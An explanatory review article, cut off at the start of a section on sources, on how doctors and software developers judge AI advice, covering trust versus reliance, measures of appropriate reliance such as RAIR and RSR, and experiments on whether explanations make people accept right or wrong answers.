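# Acting on AI advice in medicine and software: how users' perceptions of an answer relate to its correctness

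## What lies between seeing AI advice and acting on it?

AI advice is any output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a person may act on or reject, such as a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation, a few lines of code or a proposed change to a whole program. Much of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), which produce text or code in response to a prompt. Doctors and software developers receive such advice in their ordinary work, and some of it is wrong. They seldom know which part is wrong when they have to decide whether to act on it, so they go by how the answer reads, whether it matches other answers and whether it seems to help. Researchers study how people make that decision and how often they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

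The American Medical Association (AMA) found in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* that 72% of responding US doctors used at least one AI application in their practice in early 2026. (The AMA's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

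### From output to outcome

For example, a family doctor sees a 45-year-old woman who has been tired and breathless for three weeks, and suspects asthma. She types her findings into an AI tool, which suggests iron-deficiency anaemia from heavy periods instead. The answer reads fluently and fits two details of the patient's history, and she now judges anaemia more likely than asthma. She can check part of this diagnosis with a blood test, which shows low iron the next day. She prescribes iron tablets and asks the patient to return in three months. The outcome depends on what is causing the anaemia. The patient recovers if the cause is heavy periods. But if it is a slow bleed from a bowel tumour, the tablets may improve the blood count for a while, and the doctor may not learn of the tumour until the following year.

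A developer at an online shop might need a function that finds a customer's orders by name. His editor displays a suggestion within seconds. The code is short, the variable names are sensible, and the style matches the rest of the file, so he judges that it will do. He runs it with two customers' names, gets the right orders both times, and accepts it. But the function inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can therefore read everybody's orders, and it may be years before anyone finds the flaw.

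Both people checked the advice, but they tested something easier than what mattered. The blood test showed low iron but not its cause, and the two trial runs used only ordinary names, not hostile ones. Better checks existed, but they had a higher verification cost, which is the time and effort needed to find out whether AI advice is right.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which a person judges whether to follow AI advice by weighing how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and what they could gain or lose from each result. How an answer looks mainly affects the first estimate. The second depends a good deal on whether the person has an initial judgement, meaning a decision reached before seeing the AI advice. The doctor had one (asthma), but the developer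 had not written his own version, so he had nothing to compare the suggestion with.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes two ways a clinician might reach a decision with AI advice. One clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats the output as one item of evidence and investigates any disagreement. Another starts from the output and defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, not as types of doctor that anyone has counted. There is some reason to think that clinicians often lack firm initial judgements, though. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of queries to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, which found that clinicians often asked questions outside their own specialty.

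Only some of these steps leave a record. A chat log preserves the output and whatever the user typed next, which may include a request for sources or a challenge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that it shows little of the user's private beliefs or later decisions. To learn about those, somebody has to ask the user or watch what happens to the patient or the code.

### Three research traditions

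Psychologists had a method for studying advice well before anyone took it from a chatbot. In a judge–advisor experiment, the participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. Researchers summarise the revision as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, an AI tool displays 60%, and the doctor settles on 32%, the doctor has moved 12 of a possible 40 points, a "weight of advice" of 0.3. Participants in experiments on advice typically move about that far, which is less than they should if the adviser's estimate is as good as their own. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, reviewed 143 studies and found two separate literatures, one of laboratory experiments and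 one of field observation inside organisations. Research on AI advice took from the laboratory work the habit of recording the initial judgement, without which nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything. However, the weight of advice measures only how far people move towards the advice, not whether the advice was correct.

Engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots, ships and factories were more concerned with error. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this work in *Trust in automation* and gave two examples. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Earlier writers had called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Lee and See argued that both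 depend in part on how well people's trust matches what the machine can do, so a designer who only raises trust may replace disuse with misuse.

A third group of researchers, in information systems, studied why people take up new tools. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) compared two beliefs as predictors of use. Perceived usefulness is the user's belief that a tool helps them do a task better or faster, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it takes little effort. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both of his studies. These two beliefs became the core of the technology acceptance model. According to the overview *Technology Acceptance Model*, researchers measured acceptance by asking people how much they currently used a system, and intention by asking how much they expected to use it.

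That measure concerns the tool, not any particular answer. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adoption, a professional's voluntary and consistent use of an AI tool, from reliance, the rate at which AI output replaces the professional's initial decisions. A doctor can consult a tool daily because she finds it useful and still reject much of what it displays. Davis's correlations do not establish whether perceived usefulness also affects what she does with a given diagnosis.

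### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice when making a decision. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

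Circumstances often keep people from using a system they trust. Lee and See note that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely on AI advice for everyday reasons that have little to do with believing it, such as saving time and reducing workload.

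Students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI answers shallow and prone to invention, and said they trusted them less than answers from human experts. They still relied on the AI more, partly because asking it had social advantages over asking an expert. Interviews like these are good evidence that people can rely more on a source they trust less, but not of how common this is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a trust questionnaire with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations and found a correlation of 0.425, which means trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. That link is strong enough to make trust worth asking about, but too weak to predict from a survey what one doctor will do with the next answer.

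Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice was correct. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, as the developer did, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated advice with too little regard for contrary evidence. Overreliance can result from automation bias or from other causes, such as a deadline.

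A user can trust a tool to the right degree and still not rely on it appropriately. If a tool gives 100 pieces of advice and 90 are right, a user who knows this and accepts everything overrelies ten times. Another user tries to match the tool's accuracy by rejecting ten pieces, but can't tell good advice from bad and so picks the ten at random. On average, this user avoids one error and loses nine right answers, even though the acceptance rate exactly matches the tool's accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, the second user's trust has calibration, meaning that it matches the system's capability, but no resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

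Researchers have not fully agreed on what "appropriate" reliance requires. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition, that people rely appropriately if they agree with right recommendations and disagree with wrong ones, but warns that the literature had not defined the term well. Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter definition from Schemmer and colleagues, which requires that the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. The two definitions can classify the same decision differently, as when a doctor already suspects anaemia and the tool then correctly displays anaemia. Her decision meets the looser definition because it matches correct advice, but it may not meet the stricter one, since she may not have judged whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), exclude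 such cases.

Trust is still useful as a warning sign. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests the idea that people are liable to reject correct advice when their trust is low, and that this is the time to show them an explanation supporting the advice.

### How the two settings differ

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Much of what researchers know about reliance on AI in general therefore comes from people who are neither doctors nor developers and who have little at stake in the tasks. Clinics and software teams also differ from each other in ways that affect every step after a user judges the advice.

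| | A suggested diagnosis | A suggested code change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Usually exists; may emerge in minutes, after weeks or never | Exists if the requirement is clear; many failures appear on the first run |
| Verification cost | From a routine blood test to a biopsy | From seconds for a test run to hours of reading |
| Who bears the harm | The patient first, then the doctor who answers for the decision | The software's users, the employer, the colleagues who repair it |
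| Undoing the action | The doctor can stop a drug but cannot reverse an operation or recover lost months | The developer can restore earlier code but cannot recall leaked data |

As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people can judge medical and programming advice against outcomes or technical standards, which they cannot do with advice about a career or a relationship. A developer can often run code at once and see whether it crashes, while a doctor may get confirmation weeks later, or never, if the patient recovers without treatment or goes to another hospital. This contrast has exceptions. An electrocardiogram can settle some cardiac questions in minutes, and tests would miss the flaw in the online shop's code unless someone designed one to simulate an attack.

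Checking a diagnosis also burdens someone other than the person who decides to check. A biopsy takes the doctor's time, but the patient undergoes it. When a developer spends an afternoon reading a suggested change line by line, the burden falls on him and his employer, and the time spent offsets the time the suggestion was supposed to save.

A wrong diagnosis can do severe harm with or without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. AI advice makes responsibility harder to assign. Sánchez notes that an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unassisted judgement, whereas responsibility for an assisted one is spread across the developers of the system, the institution that deploys it and the clinician who uses it. In software, the harm often falls on people the developer will never meet,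 such as the customers whose orders a stranger can now read.

Developers can undo decisions unusually easily. Teams commonly keep a record of every version of their code, and many require a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins a project. A developer in doubt can therefore accept a change on a private copy, see what breaks and go back, which makes accepting the change an easy way to check it. This works less well with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes over many steps, because a command that deletes live data takes effect before any review. Doctors can do something roughly similar with a trial of treatment, in which a patient's response to a drug serves as evidence about the diagnosis. But the patient bears the risk, and a temporary improvement, like the one that iron tablets can bring, may support the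 wrong diagnosis.

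## How is appropriate reliance measured?

To judge whether someone relied on AI advice appropriately, a researcher needs to know the person's initial judgment, the AI's advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer. Most experiments collect this information as judge–advisor experiments do, by asking participants for an answer before they see the advice and another afterward. Raees and Papangelis found multi-step procedures of this kind in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

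### Eight patterns

A person's initial judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which makes eight patterns. The pattern 100, for example, means the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) named four of the eight patterns in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

| Pattern | What happens | Name |
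|---|---|---|
| 111 | Person and AI are both right; the person keeps the answer | |
| 110 | Both are right; the person changes to a wrong answer | |
| 101 | Only the person is right, and keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| 100 | Only the person is right, but switches to the AI's wrong answer | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |
| 011 | Only the AI is right, and the person switches to its answer | Correct AI reliance |
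| 010 | Only the AI is right, but the person keeps the wrong answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| 001 | Both are wrong; the person arrives at the right answer | |
| 000 | Both are wrong; the final answer is wrong too | |

Schemmer and colleagues count only the four named patterns. Both they and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leave out answers that the AI confirmed, because the advice may not have influenced those answers. A person who drops an answer the AI has just confirmed is not following its advice.

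This rule works well for yes-or-no questions, where a person and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer. But a diagnosis has many possible answers, so both can be wrong in different ways. The family doctor first suspected asthma, then accepted the AI's suggestion of anaemia from heavy periods. If the patient's anaemia in fact comes from a bowel tumour, her decision has the pattern 000. The rule excludes it because her first answer was also wrong, even though wrong advice changed her mind.

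### The formulas

In the table, N011 is the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used four of these five measures. The weight of advice is the measure used in judge–advisor studies for numerical estimates.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway, and whether it was right |
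| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer / cases where the initial judgement differed from the advice | Whether the switches were right |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate) | Whether the advice was nearer the truth; it has no value if the advice equals the initial estimate |
| RAIR | N011 / (N011 + N010) | What the person does with wrong advice |
| RSR | N101 / (N101 + N100) | What the person does with right advice |

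A skilled person will agree with a good AI most of the time without relying on it, so a high agreement rate can come from skill, reliance or both. The switch rate avoids this problem by including only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separate those cases by whether the AI or the person was right.

Neither RAIR nor RSR is very informative alone, because someone who always accepts the advice has a perfect RAIR and someone who always ignores it has a perfect RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on the features the AI had used, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

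RAIR and RSR also have to be read together because neither alone shows whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, whoever is right, has a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two add up to 1, as they would for any other fixed percentage, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that the person can tell the difference.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment is a good test of this. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were real or fake, and chose 16 reviews per person so that the AI was right on half of them. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when they were right and 70% of the time when they were wrong, so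 they were hardly distinguishing at all. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR fell to 69%, a fall small enough to be chance. That is a modest improvement in telling advice apart. (Each RSR rests on few decisions. The AI was wrong on eight reviews per person, and participants got only a little over half right alone, so a typical participant had about four chances to show correct self-reliance.)

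In the same experiment, participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it is right.

### Two users who both get 80 right

Consider 100 yes-or-no cases in which the person is right 70 times before seeing any advice and the AI is right 80 times.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
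| **Person right at first** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong at first** | 20 | 10 |

In this example, User A takes the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right and keeps their own in 6 of the 10 cases where only their own is right. User B always takes the AI's answer. Neither user changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 14/20 = 0.7 | 20/20 = 1 |
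| RSR | 6/10 = 0.6 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Switch rate | 18/30 = 60% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 100% |
| Right at the end | 60 + 14 + 6 = 80 | 60 + 20 + 0 = 80 |

Both users get more cases right than the 70 they would have got alone, but neither beats the AI. Someone who always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it would get 90, because both are wrong in the other ten cases.

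Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for beating the AI. The right answers a user rescues from wrong advice must outnumber those the user loses by rejecting right advice:

RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

User A gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 right answers and loses 0.3 × 20 = 6, so judging the advice produces the same number of right answers as accepting it unread.

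Final accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people can judge advice, although 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported it. A third user who tosses a coin at every disagreement would expect to get 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 right. This user could reach 80 by accepting every suggestion, or by rejecting all ten wrong suggestions while still accepting ten of the right ones. Accuracy rises by five either way, but the number of switches doubles from 15 to 30 in the first case and falls to 10 in the second. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, Schoeffer makes the general points that blindly following more advice can raise accuracy and that equal gains can come from opposite changes in behaviour.

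The same thing can happen to a score with "appropriate reliance" in its name. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Written explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice. The explanations did this by making participants follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, which raised the score because the AI was right in 75% of cases.

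If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the person's stays at 70%, the split that most favours the person is one where they are right in all five cases that the AI gets wrong. Of 100 cases, both are then right in 65, only the AI in 30 and only the person in 5. User A, with the same RAIR and RSR as before, gets 65 + 21 + 3 = 89 right, while User B gets 95. User A now corrects three of the AI's errors but rejects nine of its correct suggestions. To beat the AI with an RSR of 0.6, User A would need a RAIR above 0.9, compared with above 0.7 before. Even a user who caught all five errors would beat the AI only if they rejected no more than four of the 30 correct suggestions. If the person is also wrong in those five cases, no way of choosing between the two answers can beat always accepting the AI's.

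This calculation gives all errors equal weight. A doctor may reasonably reject some correct advice and order a few unnecessary tests if doing so catches one tumour that would otherwise be missed.

### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis sort the measures into three views. Ten of their 22 experiments used the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the initial judgement. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Only two used the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and others proposed in 2023. It classifies all eight patterns by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can be unintuitive. For example, a person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance".

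The choice of view can change the results a great deal. In the example where the AI is right 80 times out of 100, User A ends up with the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, so overreliance is 70% under the traditional view. The appropriateness view excludes 10 of those 14 cases because User A would have got them wrong anyway, which leaves overreliance in 4 cases out of 10, or 40%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 4 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13%. Comparing "overreliance" rates from two experiments therefore requires checking what each one divided by.

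Clinical researchers have built further measures from the eight patterns. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos, then saw an AI's second opinion. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the tasks. They call pattern 100 misuse and pattern 010 disuse. Deference is the share of disagreements in which the doctor switches to the AI's answer, and determination is the remaining share. Across the studies, deference was 0.28 and determination 0.72.

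They also define two biases, using the odds of each pattern (its count divided by the count of all other cases):

automation bias = log (odds of 100 / odds of 101)

self-anchoring bias = log (odds of 010 / odds of 011)

Zero means that doctors went wrong as often as they went right in that kind of disagreement, and a positive number means they went wrong more often. Automation bias was negative (the paper has two pooled figures, −1.5 and −1.83) and self-anchoring bias was positive (0.7 and 0.56). Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse was the bigger problem. But these signs are partly due to how seldom the doctors switched. Doctors who kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would score roughly −1 on automation bias and +1 on self-anchoring bias. The actual figures are somewhat better on both measures, so the doctors could probably tell right advice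 from wrong to some extent.

I would be more careful with the paper's overall appropriate reliance score.

 

That score is the share of all cases that show the patterns 011, 101 or 001, plus cases of 111 in which the doctor's confidence rose and cases of 000 in which it fell. The pooled result was 0.28, which is "poor" on the paper's scale. But when a doctor is right, the AI agrees and the doctor's confidence doesn't change, the case doesn't count as a success. In the example above, a user who picked the right answer in every disagreement would score only 30/100 = 0.3, or "fair", unless their confidence also moved in the cases where the AI agreed. The AI contradicted the doctors in 27% of cases, so even perfect choices in those cases could not have raised the score much. A score of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that doctors handled 72% of the advice badly.

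### Judging the outcome or the policy

All of these measures depend on who turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it on two grounds. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known, so a patient who relies on the best doctor in the world and has bad luck would be judged to have relied inappropriately. Second, two identical decisions can get opposite grades. If a bank receives two loan applications with the same details and the AI recommends approving both, following the advice was "appropriate" for the borrower who repays and "inappropriate" for the one who defaults.

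The paper's alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would alone. On this view, if someone who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer, it is appropriate for them to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

How well people can be expected to rely on AI advice depends on what they know. A person who knows only how accurate they and the AI have been in the past can do no better than always follow the more accurate one. Knowing details of the case can help them do better. Experienced photographers, for example, leave a camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow, where it tends to err. The content of the advice can also help. A user who knows that an AI almost never raises a false alarm can accept its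 alarms and check only its all-clears.

The weakness of grading the policy is that someone has to decide what the user could have known. The developer at the online shop might have had good reason to think that short suggestions like the one he accepted usually work. Whether his policy was reasonable depends on whether he should also have tested the function with hostile input, which can't be determined from accuracy figures. Grading by outcome avoids this judgment and needs only the data. It also identifies people whose policy sounds sensible but rests on a mistaken estimate of their own or the AI's accuracy.

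Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If an AI's errors are random, users can't detect them, and the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate, the user or the AI. If the errors follow a pattern, users can learn to spot them, so it makes sense to measure how many they caught. When two groups see the same cases, undetectable errors hurt both alike, so outcome measures are a reasonable way to compare the groups, but they are a bad way to judge one doctor's decision about one patient.

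Neither kind of grade measures how well a person and an AI do together. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the hypothetical example of Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with accuracies of 80% and 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery gets 10% + (80% of the remaining 90%) = 82% right, while Blake gets 55%.

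### Wrong rate or wrong cases?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier experiments. People with AI advice often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have relied on it more. Yet they lost accuracy mainly by accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have relied on it less.

Their solution is to separate how often people follow the advice from which advice they follow. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and then compare four scores:

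- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following oneself.
- The benchmark is the best expected score that an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case, with the information available.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
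- The last is the real person's score.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well, and it serves as the unit of measurement:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

In the example with an 80-accurate AI, suppose perfect selection is possible. The baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 90, so losses are divided by the difference, 10. User A followed the AI in 18 of 30 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who accepted advice 18 times would accept only correct advice and score 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. User A's reliance loss is (90 − 88)/10 = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (88 − 80)/10 = 0.8. User B followed the AI in all 30 disagreements, and even an ideal decision-maker who did the same would score 80. User B's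 reliance loss is 1, and the discrimination loss is 0. User A accepts about the right amount of advice but often accepts the wrong advice, so would gain most from help telling correct advice from incorrect. User B would have to start rejecting some advice before that skill could help.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with questions from the US law school admission test. They suspected that the AI's explanations had caused overreliance and so failed to improve results. Participants did follow the AI too often, but the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which advice to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have achieved little. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above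 the baseline, which left almost nothing to gain from human judgement. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

This approach judges policies, because its benchmark is the expected score given what the decision-maker could see. In practice, hindsight is hard to keep out. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, the data contain only one outcome for each, and a calculation that treats that outcome as predictable overstates how well even an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues used this generous calculation for their main results, then checked their conclusions against a stricter version that groups similar cases. The worked example has the same problem. If nothing in the cases reveals which advice is wrong, the true benchmark is 80, there is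 nothing to gain by choosing which advice to follow, and User B is already doing as well as possible.

### When there is no single answer to accept

RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' losses all need an initial judgement, and asking for one can change what people do. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already committed to an answer may hold on to it, which could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. A researcher could instead estimate the initial judgement from the answers of other people who worked without AI, but that gives only an approximation for any one person. (Software can also combine the two judgements without showing anybody the advice, and then there is no reliance to measure.)

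Appropriate reliance is even harder to measure in conversations with an LLM. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM may argue for two options without recommending either, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. Its influence can also build up over many turns, until nobody can tell which ideas were the user's own. They suggest tracking how much of the output users adopt at each turn, whether they open the sources, and how they respond to errors that researchers have planted. They also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve their goal, and would define overreliance as relying on the LLM and failing to achieve that goal. This approach suits tasks without a single right answer, but it brings back the problem of luck, since a patient can get worse after the best available treatment.

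For text and code, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one version into another. It can show how much of a suggestion remains in the finished work, but not whether what remains is correct. The developer at the online shop could rename every variable in the suggested function and reorder half its lines, but still keep the line that lets strangers read his customers' orders.

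## Which features of an answer make people accept it?

A visible feature of an answer can help someone judge its correctness only if the feature differs between right and wrong answers. If an AI tool attaches an explanation to every diagnosis, a doctor can't tell from the presence of an explanation whether a diagnosis is right, although a flaw in the explanation might help her judge. Having an explanation may still make her more willing to accept the diagnosis. Experiments on such features are therefore most useful when they include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

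### Explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on which features of an LLM's answer make people accept it. The researchers recruited 308 US adults online and gave each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They had prepared the responses beforehand with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, so that they could control whether the answer was right, whether an explanation followed it and whether it came with links to three sources. Combining these features gave eight kinds of response (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), and every participant saw each kind once, attached to a randomly chosen question.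 Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants did not know this and got no feedback during the task.

Each explanation in this study was a paragraph of supporting details. To get one for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. Such a paragraph supports the answer but may not describe how the model arrived at it. In a smaller preliminary study by the same team, however, 9 of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it reached its answers.

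The researchers recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta (agreement) and how confident they were in that answer, from 1 to 7. Participants also rated each response's "actionability", meaning how far it included information that helped them decide on a final answer.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
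| Agreement, Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence, Theta right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence, Theta wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Actionability, Theta right | 2.56 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 6.13 |
| Actionability, Theta wrong | 2.91 | 5.32 | 4.59 | 5.62 |

Without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They tested 32 questions on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. They did not record participants' initial judgements, so these data can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

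Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Each percentage is based on 308 responses and has a margin of error of about five points, so the rise for wrong answers alone could be due to chance. But when the response included sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by more, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Explanations therefore probably made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether or not they were right.

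Participants had trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one. Asked how well Theta had justified its answer, they gave explanations without sources 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity. Only about 28% of participants wrote a follow-up question after an answer with an explanation, whether it was right or wrong, compared with 71.4% after a right answer and 65.3% after a wrong one when there was no explanation.

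Checking the steps of an explanation can reveal a mistake only if the mistake is in the explanation and the reader knows enough to find it. An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still support the wrong action. The family doctor's AI tool could correctly explain that heavy periods cause iron deficiency, which causes tiredness, but this would not rule out a bowel tumour. A comment above the online shop's function might accurately describe how it finds a customer's orders without mentioning what happens when a visitor types database code.

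Experiments with doctors have mostly tested a different kind of explanation, which marks the part of an image that led to the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine reviewed chest X-rays together with a suggested diagnosis. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved the diagnostic accuracy of the internal and emergency doctors by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be chance. Every suggested diagnosis was correct, so "accuracy" here means how often doctors accepted correct advice, and the experiment did not test overreliance.

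*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* scored 76 dermatologists on a measure that penalises both missed melanomas and false alarms. They averaged 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. Individually, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

Image explanations were much less useful when the AI was systematically wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which areas of the X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss, even though a main purpose of such explanations is to reveal when a model relies on the wrong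 parts of an image.

Explanations do not always increase acceptance either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that proposes changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when the ward expects too many staff. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses each reviewed six proposals with a short reason under each and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 proposals with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was nearly the same (5.75 and 5.69 out of 7).

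Yet participants liked the explanations. Of 49 interview remarks about explanations, 32 were positive and four negative, and five people said that reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice when it came with reasons (a median of 23.7%, against 18.8%) and a smaller share looking at the shift plan itself (63.5%, against 71.2%). Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the reasons replaced some of the checking and mainly reassured people. This is plausible, but sixteen participants are too few to rule out a modest effect on acceptance, and three of them never noticed the explanations. The reasons also gave very little detail, often no more than "reduction of overstaffing". The study did not grade the proposals as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the steady acceptance rate was appropriate.

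The two studies' results probably differ because participants had different information for judging an answer that came without an explanation. Theta's unexplained answer was one sentence on a question that participants found hard, and 28 of them wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. The ward managers could see the whole shift plan and had years of experience making such plans, so they could judge each proposal without an explanation.

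### Sources

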